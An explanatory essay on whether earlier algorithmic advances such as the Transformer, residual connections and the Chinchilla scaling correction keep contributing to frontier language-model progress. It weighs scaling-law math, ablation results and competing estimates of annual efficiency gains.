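# Whether earlier algorithmic advances keep contributing to frontier AI progress

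## What it means for an old advance to keep contributing

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have improved because developers train them with far more computing power and have found better ways to use it, through new network architectures, new optimizers (the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training), better training settings and better training text. Some of these advances are old by the field's standards. In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft introduced the residual connection, which adds each layer's output to a running total so that a signal can cross a very deep network without every layer rewriting it. In 2017, Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the Transformer, an architecture that lets a model draw directly on distant words in the text as it processes each word. Do these two ideas still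 make a 2026 model better, and if so, by how much?

Both the Transformer and the residual connection appear in current models, though the residual connection has changed form. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes models that keep the Transformer but replace the plain residual connection with a version that has several running totals and mixes them. (DeepSeek estimated that V4 trailed the frontier, meaning the most capable models of its date, by three to six months on reasoning tests.) Kimi K3, another large Chinese model, also replaces the plain connection's fixed sum. According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), each K3 layer takes in a learned weighted mixture of at most nine earlier signals.

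Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals*, compared plain residual connections with three successors. To reach the same prediction error, a model with plain residual connections needed 1.30 times as much compute as one with DeepSeek's version, 1.35 times as much as one with Kimi's, and 1.58 times as much as one with a new variant of their own. They have an interest in promoting their variant, and the largest model whose test scores they report has 28 billion parameters, against 1.6 trillion for the larger V4 model. The figures show how far the successors beat the 2015 design, but measuring the value of the design itself would require a comparison with a network that has no residual path.

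### Compute, loss and the scaling law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. DeepSeek trained its larger V4 model on 33 trillion tokens, and the model uses 49 billion of its parameters for each token, so the rule gives roughly 10^25 FLOP.

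That estimate covers pretraining, the first and broadest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token. Post-training then shapes the model for tasks and reasoning. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding. Each learned first from high-quality examples and then through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and a reward signal strengthens what worked. DeepSeek then trained a single model to match the specialists.

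Researchers score pretraining by its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. Lower is better, and differences that look trivial can matter. In an 18-billion-parameter model, replacing plain residual connections with Qin and colleagues' variant lowered the loss from 1.799 to 1.750, and the average score on twelve standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, math and code rose from 37.5 to 45.7 percent.

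As compute grows, loss falls along a fairly regular curve, which researchers describe with a scaling law:

L(C) = E + a·C^(−α)

Here C is training compute and L(C) is the loss a method reaches with it. E is the loss that no amount of compute removes, because most sentences could continue in several ways. The rest, a·C^(−α), is the reducible loss, which shrinks as compute grows. The coefficient a sets its size, and the scaling exponent α sets how fast it falls. Exponents are small. With α = 0.10, for example, doubling the compute removes about 7 percent of the reducible loss, and ten times the compute removes about 21 percent.

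Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat E as a property of the text, the same for every model that trains on it, so a better architecture or optimizer changes a or α but not E. They set E at 1.9 for all the architectures they tested on C4, a public collection of web pages. Qin and colleagues used 0.72 with other data. Better data is harder to place on the curve, because a model can reach a lower loss simply by training on text that is easier to predict.

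### The compute-equivalent gain

Suppose that an old method A follows the curve with a and α, and a new method A′ follows it with a′ and α′, on the same text. The compute-equivalent gain f(C) is the factor by which the new method cuts the bill: A′ with compute C/f(C) matches A with compute C. To find it, set the two reducible losses equal:

a·C^(−α) = a′·(C/f)^(−α′)

Solving for f gives

f(C) = (a/a′)^(1/α′) · C^(1 − α/α′)

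If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and f is constant. Such an advance is scale-invariant, so a method that halves the compute needed for a small experiment also halves the compute needed for a frontier training run. If α′ is larger than α, f grows with compute and the advance is scale-dependent.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the old method has α = 0.08 and the new one has α′ = 0.10. Then 1 − 0.08/0.10 = 0.2, so f grows as C^0.2. If the new method saves a factor of 3 at some small compute budget, it saves a factor of 30 at a budget 100,000 times larger, since 100,000^0.2 = 10, even without any further invention. If the two exponents are swapped, the gain instead decays as C^(−0.25). A method that saves a factor of 2 in a small test then breaks even at 16 times the compute and performs worse than the old method beyond that.

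Gaps of this size do occur, at least in small models. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, the older type of network it displaced. For most techniques, the published evidence is a single number. The 1.58 from Qin and colleagues, for example, is an average over four model sizes, so it doesn't show whether the gain was steady or changed across those sizes.

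The same distinction applies when researchers plot test scores instead of loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) relates a model's capability score to the logarithm of its training compute with a straight line. A scale-invariant advance shifts the line up, and a scale-dependent one changes its slope. The paper's main estimates assume that advances only shift the line, because testing for changes in slope would require frontier models trained with widely different amounts of compute.

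A model's effective compute is the amount of training compute that a fixed older method, the reference algorithm, would have needed to get the same result. It equals the model's actual training compute multiplied by its efficiency gain over the reference algorithm. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, uses this definition but notes that it fits distillation badly. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, lets developers reproduce existing abilities with much less compute, but it does not let a developer with the largest budget go beyond those abilities.

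With a constant gain, effective compute grows in proportion to actual compute. In the invented example it grows faster, as actual compute to the power 1.25, so a developer who already uses the new method and increases its compute 10,000-fold gets 100,000 times as much effective compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) also treats a change of exponent as a factor that multiplies a growth rate. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, the invented method's gain would increase by about 42 percent a year without any new idea.

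An old advance can improve today's models without explaining any of their recent progress. A scale-invariant twofold gain from 2017 still doubles the effective compute of a 2026 model, but it also doubled that of the 2025 model, so it accounts for none of the difference between them. A scale-dependent advance accounts for part of the difference whenever compute budgets grow.

This also limits what a single figure can establish. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that better algorithms cut the training needed to reach GPT-2's pretraining loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, was small by current standards. As they acknowledge, a fuller account would allow for how the gains vary with scale and for performance on actual tasks, and the factor at frontier scale could be well above or below 700.

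### Three senses of "contributing"

A technique can contribute to a 2026 model in three senses. It may still be part of the model's recipe (the architecture, optimizer, initialization and training settings). Removing it from that recipe may make the model worse. Or it may have led to the technique that replaced it. A developer's technical report usually shows whether a technique is in the recipe, but it takes an experiment to find out whether removing it would make the model worse.

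In an ablation, researchers remove or revert one component, train the model again and compare the results. Qin and colleagues tested their own design this way in a 10-billion-parameter model. When they removed the small filters that give each stream a different view of nearby text, the loss rose from 1.847 to 1.862, which undid most of the improvement over Kimi's version, whose loss was 1.867. Gundlach and colleagues changed one part at a time in a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer and measured the compute it needed to reach a fixed loss.

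Ablations can overstate how much components contribute together. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate results for four newer components and expected a combined gain of 3.55x. The measured gain was 1.33x from fitted scaling laws, or 2.7x from individual training curves. They compare ablation to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in a Model T because the surrounding parts weren't designed for it, so the test would overstate the modern engine's advantage.

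Layer normalization, a technique from 2016, shows how the senses come apart. It keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range by subtracting their average and then rescaling them. RMSNorm, from 2019, skips the subtraction. Gundlach and colleagues use RMSNorm in their modern recipe, and found that it improved training efficiency by 9 percent over layer normalization. The older technique is therefore absent from that recipe, and putting it back would cost a little. Yet RMSNorm is layer normalization with one step left out, so the 2016 idea contributes by descent and in no other way. The cosine learning-rate schedule, a rule for shrinking the size of the model's adjustments as training goes on, is the reverse case. It is in the recipe, but swapping it for other common schedules changed efficiency by less than 5 percent. (A schedule can also make training more stable, a benefit that a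 count of FLOP misses.)

The residual connection is harder to classify. In *mHC* (2025), DeepSeek examined Hyper-Connections, an earlier attempt to replace the single running total with several. The wider design lost the identity mapping, which lets a signal pass through a layer unchanged, and training became unstable. DeepSeek restored this property by requiring the weights that mix the totals to be non-negative and each row and column of those weights to sum to one. V4 thus no longer contains the 2015 formula, but it still depends on the identity mapping, which that formula provided without added constraints.

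### Four views of the record

Researchers explain the history of these advances in four ways, and a person can hold more than one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) is the main source for the view that gains accumulate, with each advance multiplying the value of compute by a similar factor at every scale. Changes in the scaling exponent hardly mattered in its statistical fits. Gundlach and colleagues argue that a few old advances, above all the Transformer, become more valuable as training grows and account for most of the gain they could reconstruct. Practitioners such as Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, hold that many other advances fail to carry over to larger models. Epoch AI quotes him on ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". AI researcher Beren Millidge, whose argument Epoch AI also describes, credits most of the gains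 to better data, as developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text.

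## The view that gains accumulate

The compute needed to train a language model is roughly the number of operations per token multiplied by the number of tokens. An architecture that halves the operations per token and an optimizer that halves the tokens together cut compute to a quarter, because each reduces a different factor. On this view, the efficiency of a 2026 model is the product of all such savings since the early 2010s. Even small savings compound, so ten advances that each reduce compute by a factor of 1.2 together reduce it by a factor of about 6.2.

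There are good reasons to expect old gains to last. Developers can keep a technique that works until they find a better one. Techniques also spread between companies. After DeepSeek released a strong and unusually cheap model, Dario Amodei, head of the rival developer Anthropic, predicted in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that American and Chinese developers would soon apply the model's efficiency innovations to multibillion-dollar training runs.

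Comparisons at equal compute give the view some direct support. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and gpt-oss-20b (2025) took about the same amount of compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. From this comparison, Epoch AI's Anson Ho estimates an efficiency gain of 2x to 5x a year. Over five years, that compounds to between 32x and about 3,000x.

Recent reports still calculate progress this way. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies annual gains from better hardware (1.5x), higher hardware spending (2.5x) and better algorithms to get growth in effective compute of about 10x a year, which implies roughly 2.7x from algorithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts algorithmic efficiency gains at 2x to 6x a year, based on a 2024 study. The main statistical argument for the view is also from 2024.

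### A time trend in the scaling law

For *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues collected results for more than 400 models on three long-standing collections of test text, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. They had the loss, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data for 231 of the models, which span 2012 to 2023. They then removed about 50 of these by keeping at most three models from each paper, so that a few papers with many models wouldn't dominate.

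They started from a scaling law that treats model size and data separately:

L = E + A·N^(−p) + B·D^(−q)

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The A term is the error that comes from having a finite model, and the B term is the error that comes from finite data. Time enters as a factor that inflates both N and D:

L = E + A·(N·e^(g_N·t))^(−p) + B·(D·e^(g_D·t))^(−q)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are the rates at which better methods make each parameter and each token more effective. Since compute is proportional to N times D, the two rates sum to g, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every (ln 2)/g years. If g is 1.04, the compute needed halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year.

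The formula accounts for methods only through the publication date. A model from 2020 gets the same multiplier whether it has ten million parameters or a hundred billion, and whatever techniques its developers used. The trend therefore reflects only the net gain. If researchers found new methods worth 4x in a year while older methods lost 30 percent of their combined value, the fitted gain would be 2.8x, the same as if they had found 2.8x and lost nothing. So a steady trend is not enough to establish that earlier gains lasted, though it is consistent with that view.

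In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the researchers tested about 90 versions of the formula, judging each by how well it predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 6.1 months, with a 90 percent interval of 3.3 to 11.3. Pooling the versions gave 7.5 months and a much wider interval, and the published summary rounds the result to about 8 months, with an interval of 2 to 22. An earlier version of the paper gave 8.4 months for the preferred formula, so the estimate depends on choices made during the analysis.

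The two ends of the interval imply very different gains once they compound. A halving every 22 months is a gain of about 1.5x a year, or 30-fold over nine years. A halving every two months is a gain of 64x a year, a pace the researchers doubt.

Three of the versions handled the scaling exponents differently, and some let them change over time, so that an advance could help a large model more than a small one. These versions predicted the left-out models almost as well as the preferred version did, so the data gave little reason to choose between a constant multiplier and one that varies with scale.

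At the central rate, improvements in methods between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as increasing compute about 22,000-fold. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. The researchers attributed 60 to 95 percent of the reduction in loss to compute and 5 to 40 percent to algorithms. They calculated these shares using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added.

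Algorithms' share of the improvement shrank over time. Data efficiency accounted for 44 percent of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM, but only 7 percent of the improvement between a 2018 Transformer and GPT-3. The researchers attribute this to faster growth in compute budgets. They found no sign that the rate of algorithmic progress fell after 2018.

They also estimated the Transformer's contribution at 9.6x for a modern training budget (90 percent interval 4.3x to 34.5x). Dividing 22,000 by 9.6 leaves a factor of about 2,300 for everything else, which would take eleven twofold advances or 42 advances of 1.2x each. Some of that factor may come from better training text, which the formula can't separate from better use of the same text.

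No comparison in the data shows a gain of 22,000x, or even 10,000x. The researchers point out that nobody in 2014 trained language models with huge amounts of compute, so there is no old, high-compute model for a new one to match with far less. Where they could compare models directly, progress was slower. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a large Transformer from 2019, halved every 11.7 months, and the compute needed to match a later model, ALiBi, halved every 16.6 months. At those rates, the total gain over nine years would be about 600-fold and 90-fold, respectively.

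### When better methods and bigger budgets go together

A trend that depends only on the date implies that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. They don't, and Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed why this matters. He simplified the formula by dropping E and the term for model size, and added ε, the amount by which a developer's methods are better or worse than the average for that year:

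ln L = ln B − q·(ln D + g·t + ε)

Researchers who fit this to public data know D and t but not ε. If the developers with the most data also have the best methods, loss falls with D partly because of the data and partly because of the methods. The fit attributes both effects to D, which makes q too large. The estimated rate of progress is the time coefficient divided by q, so it is too low.

The fit could instead overstate progress if better algorithms tend to be paired with smaller datasets. A company with better algorithms may be able to release the leading model with a modest amount of data, and then it has little reason to pay for more. Whitfill thinks either pattern is plausible.

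His result for large samples can be rearranged into a short formula:

estimated g = (g − k·s)/(1 + k)

Here s is the yearly growth in ln D, and k is how much ε rises with ln D among models of the same date. In an invented case where g is 0.45 and s is 0.5, the estimate is 0.26 if k is 0.25 and 0.77 if k is −0.25.

Whitfill also ran simulations with the real dataset sizes and dates from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. He set true progress at 45 percent a year. The estimate was 16.5 percent when the correlation between data and unmeasured quality was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. He warns that the exact figures depend on his assumption about how much developers differ.

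To find out whether the estimate of progress was too high or too low, he compared two values for the data exponent. Experiments that hold the methods fixed give about 0.37, whereas the fit to historical models gave about 0.04. As a first pass, he suggested that this gap could mean progress is overstated by a factor of nine, which would lengthen the halving time from eight months to six years.

The gap between the exponents is weaker evidence than it looks, because the historical fit mostly set E, the irreducible part of the loss, to zero. Total loss falls more slowly in percentage terms than reducible loss, so a fit without E produces a small exponent even if there is no selection. Omitting E also shrinks the time coefficient by about the same proportion, so the ratio of the two, which is the rate of progress, barely changes. Ho and colleagues report that putting E back made no practical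 difference to their halving times. Whitfill's general point still holds, though, because the historical data do not reveal the sign of k. He recommends experiments in which researchers assign the methods or the compute themselves.

### Compute multipliers

A developer can run such experiments by training the same model with and without a new idea. Amodei calls the result a compute multiplier. With a 2x multiplier, a company can spend $5 million to get coding performance that used to cost $10 million, or $50 million to get what used to cost $100 million. The factor is the same at both budgets, so his example describes a scale-invariant advance.

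He writes that every frontier company regularly finds many multipliers of about 1.2x and some of about 2x, and occasionally finds one of about 10x. Companies use the savings to train better models rather than to cut spending. He cites a 2020 estimate by his team of 1.68x a year and guesses that the current rate is "maybe ~4x/year". He has seen far more internal results than any outside researcher, but the essay presents none of them. The figure also helps his argument that DeepSeek's low costs were on trend and are no reason to relax export controls on chips.

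Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suspects that some of these gains are hardware gains that Amodei counts twice. Byrnes, who writes about AI safety and says he has never trained a language model, gives two invented examples. In the first, a company uses its chips at 60 percent of their peak speed, then buys more chips and drops to 40 percent because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers get back to 60 percent, which looks like a 1.5x multiplier but only makes the new chips work as well as the old ones did. In the second, new chips can do faster arithmetic with less precise numbers, and engineers adapt the training code to use it. The price falls by a factor of 1.3, which could be credited to both better chips and better software.

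Byrnes points out that gains of this sort also have a ceiling, since no chip can run faster than its peak speed. Published figures collected by a commenter on his post support him. Despite engineers' hard work, large training runs got no closer to peak speed between 2022 and 2025. Google's PaLM reached 46 percent of peak in 2022, Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 38 to 43 percent in 2024, and Llama 4 reached 39 percent in 2025.

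Whether Amodei has made a mistake depends on how his 4x figure is used. He counts new generations of hardware among the things that shift the curve, and he gives the figure right after noting that the 2020 estimate left hardware out. On that reading, 4x is the yearly fall in the dollar cost of a given level of performance. It can be multiplied by growth in spending, but multiplying it by growth in FLOP counts hardware gains twice, because cheaper chips already explain part of that growth. Dividing 4x by the 1.5x a year that *From AGI to ASI* gives for hardware leaves about 2.7x for software, very close to the 2.8x a year implied by a halving every eight months.

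So double counting is a real risk, but correcting for it still leaves an estimate far from Byrnes's own. He thinks architectures, optimizers and similar improvements have added less than 10x since 2018, or about 30 percent a year, beyond the Transformer and its proper tuning. He relies mostly on the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, with guesses for techniques they left out. One of the researchers behind those experiments noted under the post that they cover advances only up to mid-2023, and that later ones such as the Muon optimizer matter too.

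Byrnes also reads Amodei as claiming a total gain of at least 3,000x over seven years. That reading seems too strong, because Amodei gave 4x a year as the rate "today", up from 1.68x in 2020. If the rate climbed steadily, the total gain over those five years would be about 120x.

A small open project called nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73 of computing. The original cost about $43,000 in 2019, roughly 600x more. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed 6x, better learning algorithms 5x, engineering 2.5x and better data 8x. The factors other than hardware multiply to 100x in seven years, or 1.9x a year, so even his skeptical account has gains accumulating quickly, with data contributing the largest share.

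### Newer estimates

Ho now doubts much of what he and his colleagues originally inferred. In a newsletter for Epoch AI in February 2026, he called Whitfill's criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He also raised his estimate of how fast the training compute needed for a given capability falls, to a best guess of about 10x a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 50x.

The 2024 estimate covers prediction error after pretraining, while the new one covers capability and includes post-training and better data. Ho drew on several studies with results well above 3x. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which he co-wrote, gave 6x a year with its main method and 20x with an alternative one. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has an even higher figure in its title.

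Such estimates often rest on a few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the gain over a year would be 5^12, or about 240 million-fold. Ho doesn't take this figure literally, and he says his own best guess might change from one day to the next.

Ho also noticed that 10x a year implies a million-fold gain in efficiency between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later, even though their algorithms don't look very different. He suspects that better data accounts for most of the gain and that a few advances became more valuable with scale. His higher estimate therefore doesn't lend more support to the idea that many separate discoveries have accumulated.

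The latest estimate, in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is a lower gain of about 2.5x a year, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x, pooled from four estimates. Tadepalli, who works at the research organization GovAI, wanted to know how quickly a fixed stock of chips could supply more automated research, so his main input is the cost of running models. The compute needed to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell about 3.2-fold a year, after he removed the effect of better hardware. Byrnes attributes most savings of this kind to distillation from ever better large models, so Tadepalli's figure can't replace Ho's. Tadepalli also notes that existing estimates differ by a factor of ten.

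### What has to be true for gains to stack

By most of these estimates, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls several-fold each year. That decline is the product of past discoveries only if two further conditions hold.

This view assumes that an old advance keeps its value as models and training methods change. Ho and colleagues warned in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that this is probably untrue of some techniques, such as particular tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) and training settings, which may help less in larger models. They also thought that some recent advances would do little for small models. If so, one can't expect a tiny model to become 22,000 times as efficient by adding every modern technique.

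Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that if developers knew a method's gain was the same multiplier at every scale, they could measure it once, in a small model. Without that knowledge, they have to test at several scales, and the expensive tests matter most.

The other requirement is that advances don't overlap much. A method that halves the operations per token and one that halves the tokens needed should together cut training compute to about a quarter. Two methods that both stabilize training may combine less well, because the later one has less instability left to fix. For example, the four components that Gundlach and colleagues combined produced a smaller gain together than their separate results implied.

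Even modest overlap between advances can greatly reduce their combined gain. Eleven advances that each give a 2x gain multiply to about 2,000x, roughly the gain that remains in the 2024 estimate after excluding the Transformer. If each gave only 1.8x when combined with the others, the product would be about 640x.

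## The view that a few old advances grow more valuable with scale

Gundlach and colleagues, most of whom work at MIT FutureTech, a lab that studies trends in AI and computing, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency attributed to methods developed between 2012 and 2023. In experiments with small language models, undoing all the improvements they could test reduced training efficiency by less than a factor of 10. They then included published estimates for improvements they couldn't test: 2x for mixture-of-experts models, 3x for better datasets and about 1.6x for better tokenizers. The combined gain was 76x, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

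They argue that most of the missing gain appears only in large training runs, where the Transformer and one other old advance save far more compute than they do at small budgets. If so, growing compute budgets produced much of the gain that the 2024 statistical study attributed to the passage of time.

### What small models show

For the ablations, the team trained its 3.6-million-parameter Transformer on 20 tokens of web text per parameter and tried at least three learning rates for each changed part. The target was a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

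| Older choice | Newer choice | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization after each block | Normalization before each block | 1.87x |
| SGD optimizer | AdamW optimizer | 1.67x |
| Sinusoidal position signals | Rotary position signals | 1.44x |
| GeLU activation | SwiGLU activation | 1.17x |
| Layer normalization | RMSNorm | 1.09x |
| Other common learning-rate schedules | Cosine schedule | under 1.05x |

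(SGD applies one step size to all parameters, while AdamW adapts it for each. Position signals tell the model where each token stands in the text, and the activation is the nonlinear step inside a layer.)

None of these changes reached 2x. The exact values depend on the setup. Other researchers have reported gains of 10 to 70 percent from rotary position signals, and Gundlach and colleagues expect the figure to vary with text length. The SGD result required special settings because the team found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer with SGD at batch sizes above 128.

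The advances also overlapped. If the separate gains, including the gain from replacing the LSTM, multiplied in full, the modern Transformer would need 21.7 times less compute than the LSTM. At the same loss, it needed only 7.9 times less. The view that gains accumulate depends on many modest savings multiplying more or less in full, but in this test the combined gain was nearly two-thirds smaller than predicted.

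### A gap that widens

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and compresses what it has read into a fixed-size memory, so it can't look back at earlier words as a Transformer can. To test whether the Transformer's advantage changes with size, the team trained three families of models on the same text with the same tokenizer. The modern Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. A "retro" family had the same sizes but used older choices for activation, normalization, position signals and learning-rate schedule. The third family consisted of single-layer LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters.

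Learning rates were tuned separately for each family, with eight candidates tested at each of 11 sizes. Every model in the main runs was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual recommendation, so that no run would stop before its most efficient point.

After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, the team fitted these curves:

Modern Transformer: 86.2·C^(−0.093)

Retro Transformer: 74.9·C^(−0.089)

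LSTM: 39.7·C^(−0.067)

The two Transformer curves have almost the same exponent, and the team treats them as parallel, so the newer parts give about the same saving at every budget, at least in this range. Replacing AdamW with SGD also left the exponent nearly unchanged. The LSTM's exponent is clearly smaller, so it falls further behind as compute grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extending the curves to the budgets of 2017, when the Transformer was introduced, gives a factor of 77.

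Even the 29x figure seems to involve some extrapolation. On the fitted curve, an LSTM needs about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach the tighter target, but the largest LSTM in the experiment used about 10^17. That estimate is based on 40 tokens per parameter and six operations per parameter per token.

Earlier findings are mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite work on speech models in which Transformers also scaled more steeply than LSTMs, but they cite other studies, including one on machine translation, in which changing the architecture or optimizer barely changed the scaling exponent.

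### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The other advance whose value grows with compute is a correction to a rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would use about 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as many tokens.

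Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and concluded that each time developers double a model's parameters, they should also double its training tokens. To test this, they used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and four times as much training text. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and a model with 530 billion parameters across a large range of tasks. It scored 67.5 percent on the MMLU exam, over 7 points more than Gopher.

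Developers often summarize the new rule as 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts GPT-3 and Gopher at between 1 and 2. The survey traces Kaplan's error to extrapolating from the early part of training runs, which made large models with little training look better than they were. Gundlach and colleagues cite further causes, including small test models and a parameter count that left out the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token.

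Why does the error cost more as budgets grow? Gundlach and colleagues start from the loss formula that Hoffmann's team fitted, in which N again stands for parameters and D for tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The best split balances the two fractions, because a developer who puts everything into one soon gains little more from it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays nearly constant if the two exponents are similar. With this balance, the reducible loss falls with compute C as about C^(−0.154).

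Under Kaplan's rule, the number of tokens grows only as C^0.27, so the data term falls as C^(−0.27 × 0.28), or C^(−0.076), about half as fast. A larger model can't offset this, because the data term doesn't depend on model size. At very large budgets, the data term accounts for almost all of the remaining reducible loss. By the formula for f(C) given earlier, the gain from switching rules then grows as roughly C^0.51, so a hundredfold increase in compute makes switching about ten times as valuable.

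The correction makes almost no difference at modest budgets. The full formula in Gundlach and colleagues' paper gives a gain of about 1.0x at 10^19 FLOP, 1.2x at 10^20, 3.7x at 1.3 × 10^22 and 7x at 10^23, so experiments near 10^19 could hardly have exposed the mistake. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes says the correction took until 2022 partly because it made little difference until training runs became huge, and that researchers then found it fairly soon. He adds that they had to pay for many large runs to find it.

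The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule until they switched. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which rule many of them used, and DeepMind's Gopher is a clear exception. Kaplan's rule would have given it roughly 800 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens for its budget, but it had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. By the same loss formula, Gopher used about 4 times as much compute as the best allocation would have needed to reach the same loss. Following Kaplan's rule would have raised that factor to about 14.

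Other teams have since confirmed that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate. But Besiroglu and colleagues note in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) that the result is sensitive to data quality, and that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower for better text.

### Adding up the gains to 2023

To compare their results with the 22,000x estimate, Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. That was a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023, but far less than the largest runs used that year.

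On the fitted curves, the retro Transformer reaches a reducible loss of about 0.81 with that budget. An LSTM would need about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, or 1,400 times as much. (The paper reports about 1,300x, and the exponents here are rounded.) The team assumes that developers first used Transformers with Kaplan's rule and then adopted the Chinchilla correction, so it splits the gain into a factor of 352 for the move from the LSTM to a Kaplan-style Transformer and a factor of 3.7 for the correction.

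The scale-invariant advances contribute a factor of 2.6, including an assumed 2x for mixture-of-experts models. The three factors multiply to about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. The first version of the paper gave 6,930x, which still appears in the paper's conference abstract.

Because the factors multiply, the team compares them by their logarithms. The Transformer accounts for 72 percent of the logarithm of the total gain and the Chinchilla correction for 16 percent, leaving 12 percent for everything else. At 10^16 FLOP of training compute, the same accounting gives a total gain of only about 20x.

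Byrnes uses a hypothetical case to explain how this could look like a stream of discoveries. Suppose the field switches from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then only makes its models bigger. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at 2025's scale than at 2018's, algorithms appear to have improved another tenfold when measured against the LSTM, even though nobody has invented anything since the switch.

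A reader of his post, though, doubted that the 2024 study would make this mistake. Its data include many models from after 2018, trained at different dates and with different compute budgets. If later Transformers were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fit should show no progress among them. Ho and his colleagues found no sign of a slowdown after 2018. This is some evidence against the idea that the Transformer accounts for most of the progress, although dates and budgets rose together so closely that their effects are hard to separate in the data.

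### How far the evidence reaches

The conclusion about large models rests on experiments with tiny ones. In his newsletter for Epoch AI, Ho calls this extrapolation heroic and puts it at five orders of magnitude, though he otherwise thinks the paper lends the view "quite a bit of weight". The extrapolation is longer still for the LSTM, which is estimated to need about 10^25 FLOP to match a 2023 Transformer. That is eight orders of magnitude more compute than the team used to train its largest LSTM.

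Small errors in the exponents have large effects over such a distance. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the gap between the Transformer and LSTM exponents 25 percent smaller or larger while keeping the losses at 10^16 FLOP as measured. The total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. When they changed the exponents without holding those losses fixed, it ranged from 17x to 2.16 million. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction made up most of the gain in every variant, so the claim that these two mattered most is more reliable than any estimate of how much they contributed.

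Scatter in the data points puts the error in each exponent at no more than 0.001, so tuning is a bigger concern. A badly tuned LSTM would exaggerate the Transformer's advantage, and a tuning problem that got worse with size would produce a false difference in exponents. The team checked some likely problems. A standard LSTM recipe from 2017 included dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to prevent memorization. Removing dropout lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9, so the team left it out. Two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer LSTMs at every size and had a smaller exponent.

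They also admit that they found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, while the Transformer has had years of attention. Researchers long considered SGD much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until others found settings that nearly closed the gap. Better settings might likewise exist for LSTMs. For example, a single layer may work well at 20 million parameters but not at 20 billion.

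Text length could bias the comparison in either direction. The LSTM's training signal reached back only 32 tokens, which may have kept it from learning longer patterns. The Transformers worked with passages of only 128 tokens, so they had little chance to use distant context, their main strength. The experiment also compares Transformers only with the classic LSTM, and newer recurrent models may scale differently.

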